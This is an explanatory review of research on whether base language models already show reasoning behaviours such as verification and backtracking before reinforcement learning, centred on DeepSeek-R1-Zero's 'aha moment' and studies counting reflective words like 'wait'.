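# Do base language models already contain the reasoning behaviours of thinking models?

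## What would it mean for a base model to contain a reasoning behaviour?

A base model is a large language model that has been through pretraining, the first stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code. A base model continues text. Given only a maths question, it may answer it, or it may carry on with three more questions in the same style, because exam papers look like that. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured this tendency in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*. They gave several base models 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems, and had a second model judge whether each response answered the question or merely continued the text. Without any template around the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, and they call it "a nearly pure base model".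 The Qwen2.5 models, from Alibaba, answered every time.

A thinking model is a language model that, after further training, writes a long chain of reasoning before its answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first prominent one, but OpenAI published neither its reasoning chains nor its training recipe. DeepSeek-R1 followed in January 2025 with readable reasoning, open weights and a description of its training, but not the training data. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (Marjanović, Patel et al., 2025) compares R1's output on a simple maths problem with that of GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. GPT-4o pursued a single approach and never checked its answer, while R1 tried several approaches, checked its work along the way and ended with a summary.

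### Routes from one to the other

The most direct route is zero-RL, which applies reinforcement learning to the base model itself, usually with no worked reasoning examples and a reward only for a correct final answer. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, this way.

In distillation, developers fine-tune a weaker model to reproduce reasoning traces from a stronger thinking model. DeepSeek did this with six smaller models, using about 800,000 samples, of which about 600,000 were reasoning traces. DeepSeek-AI's preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) reports that distillation from R1 worked better than direct reinforcement learning for one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. Comparisons between a distilled model and its "base" should take the starting point into account, because the largest of the six started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which already had instruction tuning, according to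 the DeepSeek-AI Team's supplement (2025) to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

Developers can also distil first and apply reinforcement learning afterwards, as DeepSeek did with R1. It took R1-Zero's traces, kept those that were correct and readable, had people and a second model rewrite them in a conversational first person, fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand of the results, and then applied reinforcement learning. DeepSeek used the resulting model to generate the 600,000 traces, then went back to the original base model, fine-tuned it on the full 800,000 samples and ran reinforcement learning again. The rewriting matters to anyone who infers R1's abilities from its output. R1-Zero tends to write "we" or no pronoun, while R1 writes "I", and according to the supplement, R1's vivid manner comes mainly from "DeepSeek-engineered heuristics".

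Developers often train a base model on selected data, such as mathematics, code and synthetic reasoning, in a late stage of pretraining called mid-training, so the model may have seen reasoning examples before its release. Liu and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math saw question-and-answer data from a chat model during pretraining, and they suspect that this explains why it answers so readily. DeepSeek reports that it pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base on plain web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. The supplement adds that the large share of maths and code exposed the model to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". A reasoning habit in a base model may therefore have come from ordinary human writing, another model's output on the web, or data the developer added to teach it, and a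 result on one base model may not carry over to another.

### Four behaviours

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, identified four kinds of step that depart from the linear solutions language models usually write. Verification is systematically checking results. Backtracking is explicitly abandoning a failing approach. Subgoal setting is breaking a problem into manageable pieces, and backward chaining is reasoning from the desired outcome back to the starting point. The list is not exhaustive, and the researchers chose these four partly because they are easy to spot in text.

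An invented number puzzle shows all of them. The task is to make 42 from 2, 5, 7 and 9, using each number once.

| Line of the solution | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| 42 is 6 × 7, so if the 7 multiplies last, the other three numbers must make 6. | Backward chaining |
| First job, then: make 6 from 2, 5 and 9. | Subgoal setting |
| 9 × 2 = 18, and 18 − 5 = 13. Multiplying overshoots, so drop that and start with a subtraction. | Backtracking |
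| 9 − 5 = 4, 4 + 2 = 6, and 6 × 7 = 42. Check: each number appears once and the total is right. | Verification |

A straight-line solution would read "9 − 5 + 2 = 6, 6 × 7 = 42" and contain none of the four.

None of these lines includes a revision marker, a word such as "wait" or "hmm" that signals reconsideration. Marjanović and colleagues find that "wait" and "alternatively" often have this function in R1, so they are convenient to count. But "wait" can precede a sentence that merely repeats the last one, and a model can try one approach after another without commenting on any of them. Gandhi and colleagues saw something like this in a small Qwen model during reinforcement learning on similar number puzzles. Early on, it wrote remarks to the effect that a product was too high. Later it dropped the remarks and tried candidate solutions until one worked, a change that a keyword search would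 have recorded as a decline in checking.

### What DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero

The debate over base models starts with R1-Zero, because DeepSeek presented the model's reasoning habits as created by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek published two versions of this account, a preprint in January 2025 and a *Nature* paper that September, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*.

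Training began from DeepSeek-V3-Base. A template told the model to write a reasoning process and then an answer, each inside its own tags, and did not mention reflection or any particular strategy. The reward had two parts of equal weight, one for a correct final answer and one for the format. At each step the model wrote 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and the algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scored each response against the others in its group:

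$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for response $i$ and $G$ is the group size. If we ignore the format reward and 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes every word of the high-scoring responses more likely, including any checks and changes of direction they contain. If all 16 are wrong, every numerator is zero and the question provides no training signal about accuracy. The procedure doesn't score the reasoning itself, and it can only work on responses that the model already produces with some frequency.

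The effect on test scores was large. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for secondary-school students, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% in the *Nature* version (71.0% in the preprint). On the hardest of the five difficulty levels in MATH, accuracy rose from roughly 55% to 90%, while on the easier levels it reached 90 to 95% early in training and stayed there.

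Responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. Three people at DeepSeek listed ten reflective words, and according to the supplement, the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. The word "wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

These figures are weaker evidence of new behaviour than they look. They are counts, not rates, so longer responses would raise them even if the model reflected no more often per page. The list also includes "but" and "however", which are common in prose where nothing is being reconsidered. Guo and colleagues attribute the growth in length to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", but they report in their methods section that they doubled the maximum response length at step 8,200, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and that length and accuracy both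 jumped at that point. The spike in "wait" falls close to the same step, so the reward alone may not explain it.

The passage that made R1-Zero famous comes from an intermediate version of the model. The problem is to find the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides, rearranges, squares again, reaches a fourth-degree equation, and writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then goes back to the original equation and squares both sides again. The passage as DeepSeek printed it stops shortly afterwards, with no error identified and no answer reached. It contains a revision marker and a restart, but no evidence that the restart helped.

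The two versions also define the "aha moment" differently. In the preprint, it is when the model learns to give a problem more time "by reevaluating its initial approach", whereas in *Nature* it is a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait". Researchers soon asked whether DeepSeek-V3-Base wrote such passages before any reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's own papers are consistent with this possibility. Guo and colleagues write that R1-Zero "autonomously develops advanced problem-solving strategies", but they also conclude that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential for complex reasoning tasks". The supplement describes pretraining as the source of plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning selects and strengthens the good ones.

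### Four senses of "contain"

Whether a base model "contains" backtracking depends on which of four things the word means.

A behaviour may be *written*, meaning that the base model produces it unprompted when given a problem. A plain template that separates question from answer does not count as prompting here, although the distinction is not sharp, since DeepSeek's template mentions thinking.

A reasoning behaviour may be *elicitable*, meaning that it is rare or absent by default but a small intervention brings it out. The intervention might be inserting a single word, changing a tiny share of the model's weights, or using a steering vector, which is a direction that a researcher adds to the model's internal activations while it generates text. The size of the intervention matters, because fine-tuning on thousands of examples teaches the behaviour instead of eliciting it. Timing also matters,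 because an experimenter who inserts "wait" only after mistakes is telling the model where the mistakes are.

The behaviour may be *represented*, meaning that the model's activations track the condition that calls for it, whether or not the generated text shows this. For instance, the activations may track that the current approach is failing.

Or it may be *useful*: once the behaviour appears, the model solves more problems.

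Each of these can hold without the others. Suppose a base model attempts the puzzle above, gets as far as 9 × 2 − 5 = 13, writes "Wait, let me check", repeats 9 × 2 − 5 = 13 and submits 13 × 7 = 91. It has written at least the opening words of a check, but the check didn't help. Perhaps it writes "wait" as often after good steps as after bad ones, a habit it could have picked up from maths forums. If so, its activations need not represent failure at all. In a second model, the behaviour might be elicitable but not written. The model never writes "wait" of its own accord, but it drops the multiplication as soon as someone inserts the word. A third model might represent failure without acting on it. A classifier reading its activations could separate dead ends from promising lines quite reliably, yet the model continues down the dead ends, and no cue that anyone has tried makes it turn back.

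Usefulness is the hardest to establish, because a behaviour may help only when the model uses it at the right moments. Suppose each attempt at a puzzle of this kind succeeds one time in five, independently of the others. One attempt at each of 100 puzzles yields about 20 correct answers. If the model backtracks by discarding every first attempt and submitting a second, it still gets about 20, because it discards correct answers along with wrong ones. If it discards only the wrong answers, it keeps its 20 and gets a fifth of the remaining 80 right, for a total of about 36. (That 36% is also its pass@2, the share of problems on which at least one of two sampled answers is correct.) Both versions of the model start over in the same way and are equally good at arithmetic, so the 16 extra correct answers come entirely from starting over only after a failure.

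Finished thinking models do not always manage this either. Liu and colleagues found that R1-Zero reflects more often than its base model, but that reflection does not necessarily go with higher accuracy. Marjanović and colleagues report that R1 tends to return to formulations it has already explored, which makes it harder to explore new ones, and that each problem has a reasoning length beyond which accuracy falls.

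The claim is that reasoning training mainly teaches a model when to use steps its base model could already carry out, rather than how to carry them out. An occasional "wait" in a base model's output is weak evidence for this. For the claim to hold, a small intervention must be able to elicit the behaviours, and they must then be useful, ideally almost as useful as in the trained model. The most direct attempt to show this is the hybrid model, a base model that researchers steer at moments chosen with the help of its thinking counterpart. Problems that the trained model solves but the base model never does, however many attempts it gets, would be evidence against the claim.

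## Was the "aha moment" of R1-Zero already in its base model?

Within days of R1-Zero's release, several groups applied reinforcement learning to much smaller base models, with one to seven billion parameters. All of them reported an aha moment, usually along with longer responses. But the models may have had this behaviour before reinforcement learning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* by sampling from base models that had not gone through reinforcement learning.

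### Reflection at step zero

This pilot study covered five families of base model: Qwen2.5, Qwen2.5-Math, DeepSeek-Math, Microsoft's Rho-Math and Meta's Llama 3. Each model received 500 questions from the MATH training set, spread evenly over the five difficulty levels. For each model, the researchers used either R1-Zero's prompt template or one from SimpleRL-Zero, an open replication of R1-Zero, depending on which made the model follow instructions better. The SimpleRL-Zero template tells the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The researchers then sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures from 0.1 to 1.0 (a higher temperature makes improbable words more likely), for a total of 40,000 responses per model.

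To count reflection, Liu, Chen and colleagues compiled a list of phrases that suggest a second look, and people checked the list. They left out "wait" because it may be stray text in a base model's output. The Qwen models wrote "rethink", "recheck" and "let's correct it", DeepSeek-Math wrote "let's think again", and Llama-3.1-8B wrote none of the listed phrases. The researchers concluded that every model family except Llama 3 showed reflection without any post-training. The Qwen2.5 models showed the most, and most open replications of R1-Zero had started from Qwen2.5, so some of the behaviour those projects reported as emerging was present before they began training.

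Reflective phrases also became more frequent as the temperature rose. DeepSeek sampled at temperature 1 when it trained R1-Zero, according to *DeepSeek-R1*. If DeepSeek-V3-Base behaves like the smaller models in this respect, the responses used for reinforcement learning came from the end of the temperature range where a spontaneous "try again" is most likely.

Liu and colleagues then read responses from Qwen2.5-Math-7B to see what the reflections did. Some confirmed a correct answer, some corrected a wrong one, some turned a correct answer into a wrong one (in one example x = 12 became x = 4), and some repeated themselves without reaching an answer. The researchers call a reflection superficial if it does not lead to a better solution, and they apply the label to the last two kinds. Taken literally, the definition would also cover reflections that confirm a correct answer, but they don't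 count those.

The evidence that superficial reflection is common needs some care. Most reflective phrases in Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's output occurred in wrong answers, but this model gets most questions wrong anyway. In the group's later paper, it scored 33.0% with the same template on MATH500, a test set from the same collection. If reflection had nothing to do with correctness, about two thirds of the phrases would still appear in wrong answers. The result shows little more than that the base model's reflections don't usually lead to correct answers.

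The pilot study also included two small training runs. In one, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on Countdown, a number puzzle like the one in the previous section. The reward was 0 for an unreadable answer, 0.1 for a readable but wrong one and 1 for a correct one. Up to step 88, the model mostly learned to get the 0.1, which only requires stopping in time and putting something in the answer tags. Long, rambling responses disappeared and average length fell. After that, the model could increase its reward only by answering correctly, which on Countdown means trying more combinations, and length rose again. Someone who saw only the length curve could easily mistake this rise for an "aha moment". In the other run, on MATH problems with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the number of reflective phrases did not track response length, although that run was still going when the researchers published.

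Liu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as turning superficial reflection into effective reflection. They concede more to DeepSeek than their title suggests, since on their account the model ends training with a skill it did not reliably have at the start.

### The model R1-Zero came from

The pilot study did not include DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model DeepSeek trained to make R1-Zero. Liu and colleagues, who ran the pilot, tested it in March, in the paper that called it a nearly pure base model. They hosted the model themselves, gave it 500 MATH questions in R1-Zero's template, and reported "a decent amount of self-reflections" before any reinforcement learning.

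They had changed how they counted by then. The new list had fifteen terms, including "recheck", "re-examine" and "double-check". It left out "try again", which the pilot study had counted, because the phrase gave too many false positives. They also had GPT-4o-mini classify each response and cross-checked the results against the list, since each method makes its own mistakes. The list flagged "Increase k and check again", which is part of an ordinary search through cases, and GPT-4o-mini flagged a response that only moved on from 496 to 492 while looking for a multiple of 3. Llama, which had shown no reflective phrases in the pilot study, was now found to write "think again" frequently, so which base models appear to reflect depends partly on the list.

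The unit of the count was the question. A question scored if at least one of its eight responses contained reflection, and this makes a rare habit look common. Suppose a model reflects in 2% of its responses, independently. The chance that at least one response in eight does so is

$$1 - 0.98^8 \approx 0.15,$$

so about 75 of the 500 questions would score. The test shows that DeepSeek-V3-Base writes reflective passages, but it doesn't show that it writes them often.

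Liu and colleagues' examples vary in quality. On a question about Pascal's triangle, DeepSeek-V3-Base inserts the stage direction "awkward silence", writes "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gives a correct formula for the number of elements in the first n rows. On a word problem about dog walkers, it finds that its equation has no valid solution and sensibly proposes to look for an error. On a series that begins 1/(sin 45° sin 46°), it writes "Aha!" when it finds an identity it might use, but it has already misread the series, and its notation pairs sin 45° with sin 47° in the first term.

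If DeepSeek-V3-Base writes such passages before the first training step, then reinforcement learning did not create them. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traces the word "wait" in most models to training data. But DeepSeek also claimed that the habit grew during training, and Liu and colleagues' test does not refute that. DeepSeek's definition of the aha moment in *Nature* relies on the word "wait", which Liu and colleagues left out of both their counts. Their only evidence that DeepSeek-V3-Base writes the word is a set of printed examples, which is compatible with DeepSeek's report that "wait" was nearly absent early in training.

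R1-Zero did reflect more often than DeepSeek-V3-Base on the same questions, and it correctly answered most of those the base model got wrong. Its responses were also about eight times as long, with the average rising from 621 to 4,965 characters for correct responses and from 1,039 to 8,206 for incorrect ones.

That makes the rise harder to interpret. DeepSeek's reflective words rose five- to sevenfold, so if responses on its training problems lengthened as much as they did here, the words became no denser, and perhaps slightly sparser. The word "wait" is probably an exception, because it was almost absent at first and then spiked, which an eightfold increase in length would not explain. Density may also be the wrong measure, since a model that rechecks its work six times in a response has more chances to catch an error than one that does so once, however much text lies in between.

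Some of the extra length may be a side effect of the algorithm. In GRPO as Liu and colleagues describe it, each response's contribution to the update is divided by its length, so a long wrong answer is penalized less per token than a short one. With the score of −0.58 from the previous section's example, the penalty per token is about 0.0012 for a wrong answer of 500 tokens and about 0.00012 for one of 5,000. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with and without this division and the division by the standard deviation. Without the two divisions, responses stopped lengthening once the reward levelled off, wrong answers were much shorter, and accuracy held up. They did not test this on R1-Zero itself, and the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* has no division by length, so it is uncertain how much of the growth in R1-Zero's response length this bias explains.

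### Does the reflection help?

Comparing answers that contain reflection with answers that don't can make reflection look harmful even when it helps, because a model may reflect more on hard problems, where it also fails more often. Suppose it makes one attempt at each of 100 easy and 100 hard problems, and reflects on 10 of the easy ones and 50 of the hard ones. Without reflection it solves 90% of easy problems and 30% of hard ones, and with reflection 95% and 35%. Reflection raises accuracy by five percentage points on both kinds of problem, yet the attempts with reflection succeed 27 times in 60 (45%) and the attempts without it 96 times in 140 (69%).

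d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) made the largest set of such comparisons in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, collecting more than a million reasoning traces. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion, and sampled from them every 50 steps, starting before training. All three models attempted MATH500, but only the smallest attempted cryptic crossword clues and Rush Hour, a sliding-block puzzle.

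They define a reasoning shift as a point mid-solution where the model drops its strategy for a qualitatively different one. GPT-4o labelled the traces after they were filtered for verbal cues, and doubtful cases counted as no shift. Its labels agreed well with the majority of human labellers on MATH500 (a kappa of 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The method misses shifts that the model doesn't put into words or that are visible only in its activations.

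They reserve the term "aha moment" for something stricter. It occurs on problem $q$ at training checkpoint $k$ if all earlier checkpoints mostly failed the problem, if they rarely shifted on it, and if responses with a shift now do better than responses overall:

$$P_k(\text{correct} \mid q, \text{shift}) - P_k(\text{correct} \mid q) > \delta$$

Here $\delta$ is a threshold that the researchers set. Shifts of any kind appeared in 6.31% of traces, while the strict definition applied to 1.79% of samples. On MATH500, accuracy was lower with a shift for every model they tested, including two that they did not train:

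| Model | Responses with a shift | Accuracy without a shift | Accuracy with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.65% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.50% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 5.04% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | 2.51% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4.96% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

I put little weight on the R1 row. Elsewhere in the paper, R1's shift rate is between 0.00 and 0.25%, and a score of 54.3% is implausibly low for R1 on a test where strong models exceed 95%.

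In the paper's headline comparison, which pools all three tasks, shifts look even worse. Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 2.57% of traces with a shift and 16.44% of traces without one. But about five in six of those shifts came from Rush Hour, which the model almost never solves whether it shifts or not, so the pooled gap is largely due to Rush Hour.

Comparing traces within a single task is fairer, and comparing traces on the same problem is fairer still. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro used a regression to make the same-problem comparison. For Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH500, the accuracy penalty for a shift fell from 18 percentage points to about 8. On crosswords, shifted traces were 10.5 points more accurate overall but about 3 points more accurate on the same clue, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

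Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison for R1-Zero. They took questions on which it had reflected at least once in eight tries, sampled 100 responses to each, and compared the accuracy of responses with and without reflection. Responses with reflection were more accurate on slightly more than half the questions and no more accurate on the rest. This is weaker evidence against reflection than it may seem, because R1-Zero ended training close to the ceiling on MATH, which left little room for either group to do better on many questions.

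Comparing responses to the same question controls for difficulty, but some attempts still go worse than others. A model is more likely to change course after reaching a contradiction than when its solution is going smoothly, so shifts are more common in attempts that were already failing. The 8-point penalty that remains on MATH500 may reflect this rather than any harm from shifting.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro got around this problem by forcing the issue. After each response they queried the model again with an added line telling it to reconsider, whether the response had been right or wrong. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 32.2% to 40.6%, with 50,574 wrong answers becoming right and 23,500 right answers becoming wrong. On crosswords the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. So reconsidering can help a small model on maths, even though the model's own changes of course tend to occur in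 attempts that fail.

They also found that shifts did not become more frequent during training, whereas DeepSeek reported that they did. I don't think this is strong evidence against DeepSeek's finding. The training in their study raised Qwen2.5-1.5B only from 31% to 35% on MATH500, and Qwen2.5-7B from 61.6% to 66.4%, far smaller gains than R1-Zero made on AIME. The flat trend also depends on GPT-4o's labels, and Kou and colleagues found that automated judges can reverse a trend that human labellers see.

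### First answers and second looks

Another way to avoid the confound is to look at a single response before and after reflection. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) did this in *First Try Matters* with eight thinking models on five sets of maths problems, using 3,427 responses per model. They used a language model to find every candidate answer in a response, and defined reflection as everything after the first. People checked 426 of these candidate answers and judged 94% to be correctly identified.

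More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, right or wrong. In most cases, fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. Text after the first answer took up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Models reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones, so with this definition of reflection, difficulty biases a simple comparison in the opposite direction, making reflection look more useful than it is.

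Confirmation is not a fault in itself. If most first answers are right, a good check will mostly confirm them. The gain is also larger where problems are harder. When Kang and colleagues cut off Qwen3-8B at its first candidate answer, it lost 3.0 points on MATH500 and 5.8 on the 2025 AIME. (Some of that loss may come from errors in the small model they used to spot the first answer.)

The comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning matters more for the argument about R1-Zero. It used two thinking models that had already learned from reasoning traces. The 7-billion-parameter model gained 7.7 points in first-answer accuracy and 0.1 points from reflection. The 32-billion-parameter model gained 4.6 and 0.3 points.

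Learning from traces has a similar effect. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two instruction-tuned models on traces cut off after one, two and up to six candidate answers, with the same total number of tokens in each set. Models trained on traces with six candidates did about 4 points better than models trained on traces with one, and nearly all of the improvement was in first answers. Including more traces in which a wrong answer is followed by a right one didn't help. Whatever the proportion of such traces, the models followed a wrong candidate with a right one only 4 to 6% of the time.

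These results suggest that reinforcement learning does little to improve a model's second look at a finished answer. They are weaker evidence about backtracking, because Kang and colleagues count everything before the first finished answer as the first try. In the puzzle from the previous section, the solver gives up on multiplying before reaching an answer, so this method would include that change of course in the first try. If a model learned to abandon bad approaches sooner, the improvement would appear in their figures as better first answers.

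## When does a model learn to write "wait"?

DeepSeek's *Nature* paper defines the aha moment by the word "wait". Liu and colleagues' counts don't include that word, so their evidence that base models reflect does not explain where it comes from. Kou and colleagues looked for its origin by counting it in the output of open models, from models partway through pretraining to finished thinking models.

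Kou and colleagues counted every spelling of "wait" per 1,000 tokens in models' solutions to MATH500 problems. Unlike DeepSeek's raw counts, this rate doesn't rise just because responses are longer. They measured 120 endpoints, meaning released or final models, and intermediate checkpoints where developers had published them. They treat the word as absent if its rate is below 0.05, or one "wait" in 20,000 tokens. Models that use the word are usually far above this threshold. The median rate after fine-tuning on reasoning traces is 3.54, or about seven in a solution of 2,000 tokens.

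### Zero-RL rarely introduces the word

Eighteen zero-RL runs in the collection started from base models below the threshold. These nine base models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 families. In 17 of the runs, the trained model was still below the threshold, although accuracy on MATH500 had risen by a median of 42.9 percentage points. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, an open zero-RL model built on Qwen2.5-32B, wrote "wait" four times in 2.4 million tokens. Kou and colleagues also looked for substitutes for "wait" in their own runs on Qwen2.5-Math. After training, almost no sentences opened with "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check". Almost the only opener left from their list was "however", which doesn't necessarily signal reconsideration.

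The researchers excluded released models that scored less than half their published accuracy in this evaluation or hit the length limit in at least a fifth of their responses. They added this rule after some non-Qwen models did badly. Without it the figure would be 22 of 23, so the result does not depend on the rule.

The accuracy gains are less certain. In Kou and colleagues' run, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 16.9% to 76.0%. But Liu and colleagues measured the same base model at 50.6% with Qwen's template, 69.0% with no template and 0% with R1-Zero's template. They always took the most probable next token, while Kou and colleagues sampled at temperature 1. So part of the improvement in runs like this probably comes from the model adapting to a prompt or sampling setting that suited it badly at first. The runs are good evidence that zero-RL seldom introduces "wait", but weaker evidence that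 a model can learn to reason much better without it.

The exception among the 18 is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens, and the trained model writes it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly in self-corrections such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Under other sampling settings and seeds, the rate ranged from 0.14 to 0.37. When the same recipe was used on Qwen3-14B-Base, the final rate was 0.04. In Kou and colleagues' own GRPO run on Qwen3-4B-Base, the rate reached 0.08 during training and ended at 0.03.

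They suspect that the word was latent in Qwen3-4B-Base, because Alibaba describes a stage of Qwen3's pretraining with a larger share of reasoning and synthetic data. Even at the base model's low rate, a training step that sampled 500 responses of 1,000 tokens each would produce "wait" about once, and GRPO would reinforce it whenever that response scored above its group's average. In General-Reasoner, reinforcement learning may therefore have amplified a habit too rare for an ordinary evaluation to detect.

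The same could be true of R1-Zero, whose use of "wait" also jumped from nearly nothing. Kou and colleagues did not measure it, and none of their zero-RL runs used a base with more than 32 billion parameters, far smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base. They mention a report of self-verification emerging in a trillion-parameter zero-RL model, but that report does not give the base model's rate of "wait".

### Reasoning traces bring it in

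Four descendants of Qwen2.5-32B make the clearest comparison, because they share a base that almost never writes the word:

| Model | Training after the base | MATH500 | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 91.4% | under 0.01 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Zero-RL | 76.4% | under 0.01 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on R1's traces | 89.5% | 3.25 |
| QwQ-32B | Fine-tuning on unpublished data, then reinforcement learning | 89.6% | 4.42 |

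In the collection, developers fine-tuned 14 models on traces, starting from bases that didn't write "wait", and 13 of them came to use it. The exception, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, learned from the traces of a later version of R1 and opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. Which marker a model picks up seems to depend on the traces.

A model can also learn to write "wait" before its base version is released. OLMo-3, a fully open model family, comes with checkpoints from each stage of pretraining. The 7-billion-parameter model wrote "wait" at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens throughout the main stage. After mid-training, on data that included thinking traces, it wrote the word 4.03 times per 1,000 tokens, and 88.6% of those uses opened a sentence. The released base model writes it 4.94 times per 1,000 tokens.

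Mid-training also changed much else about the model. Checkpoints from before mid-training solved at most 0.4% of MATH500 problems, and the model solved 35.7% afterwards, so the earlier checkpoints had few real solutions in which to write "wait". The word also doesn't always mark reflection. A panel of annotators judged 2 of 27 occurrences from before mid-training to be reflective, and 15 of 27 from after it. The later share, 56%, is below the 75% threshold that Kou and colleagues had set in advance for calling the later uses reflective.

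### Reinforcement learning can multiply it or erase it

The developers of OLMo-3 also applied zero-RL to their base model and published intermediate checkpoints. The rate of "wait" rose from 4.9 per 1,000 tokens to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900 and was 12.4 in the final model. In Xiaomi's MiMo-7B, whose base model also uses the word, the rate rose from 4.95 to 6.62 under zero-RL.

OLMo-3 also began to use the word differently. Before zero-RL, 88.9% of occurrences had the form "Wait," with a capital and a comma, compared with 37.5% afterwards. The average length of sentences opening with the word fell from 11.8 words to 6.1. On one problem that the model solved at all three checkpoints compared, it wrote "wait" 10 times before training, 16 times midway and 36 times at the end, in solutions of broadly similar length. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?", while the final model wrote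 "Wait, 2 is 2/1.", returning to a value that was never in doubt.

Kou and colleagues trained the same base with a different recipe. They ran GRPO for 400 steps without the penalty that some recipes impose for drifting from the starting model. The rate of "wait" fell to 0.81 times the base's, whereas the developers' run had reached 1.58 times at the same step. With a small penalty, the ratio was 0.97. So zero-RL does not reliably increase "wait", even when the base already writes it often.

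The researchers then introduced the word themselves by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct traces with sentences that opened with "Wait,", which raised the rate to 7.52 per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the model did not write the word once in about 3.1 million tokens, while accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The researchers had predicted that reinforcement learning would amplify the word.

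Response length might explain this. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses hit the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward, so GRPO may have discouraged anything associated with long responses. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. In responses that finished, the word still fell from 7.45 to under 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, and they conclude that training penalized the marker itself. This result weakens the length explanation but doesn't rule it out, because 23.3% of the fine-tuned model's responses still hit the higher limit.

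A parallel experiment used the same traces with the neutral opener "Next," in place of "Wait,". Reinforcement learning removed most of these openers too, keeping only about 12%. Much of the loss may therefore come from GRPO removing a newly learned mannerism, though "wait" disappeared more completely than "Next,". When the opener was deleted from the traces, the model stayed below the 0.05 threshold after reinforcement learning. This is the closest the paper comes to a controlled test of whether the word comes from the training data, and it involves one small model.

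### Does "wait" follow an error?

A rise in "wait" could mean that the model catches more mistakes or only that it writes the word more freely. To tell these apart, Kou and colleagues prepared partial solutions in pairs, one with only correct steps and a copy with an injected arithmetic error. The model continued both, and the researchers recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. The hit rate (HR) is the share of faulty solutions followed by the word, and the false-alarm rate (FA) is the share of correct ones. From signal detection theory they took a measure of sensitivity, d′, and a criterion, c:

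$$d' = z(\text{HR}) - z(\text{FA}), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(\text{HR}) + z(\text{FA})\right]$$

z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A model that writes "wait" equally often after right and wrong steps has a d′ of 0, however often it writes the word. At a given d′, a model with a lower c writes "wait" more often after both right and wrong steps.

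OLMo-3's base wrote "wait" after 47.1% of faulty solutions and 19.9% of correct ones. After zero-RL the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%:

$$d'_{\text{base}} = -0.07 - (-0.85) \approx 0.77, \qquad d'_{\text{final}} = 0.63 - (-0.66) \approx 1.29$$

(The first difference is 0.77 before rounding.) The criterion fell from 0.46 to 0.01. So the word became more closely linked to errors and also more common after correct steps. Kou and colleagues had predicted that zero-RL would weaken the link to errors, but their test showed the opposite. Neither measure changed much in OLMo-3 models fine-tuned before reinforcement learning.

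Even at the end of training, a single "wait" is modest evidence of a mistake. Suppose one step in ten contains an error. Out of 1,000 steps, the base model would write "wait" after 47 of the 100 faulty steps and 179 of the 900 correct ones, so 21% of its "wait"s would follow an error. The final model would write it after 74 faulty steps and 229 correct ones, which raises the share to 24%. The test covers only injected arithmetic errors, and a model may be better or worse at detecting that a whole approach is failing.

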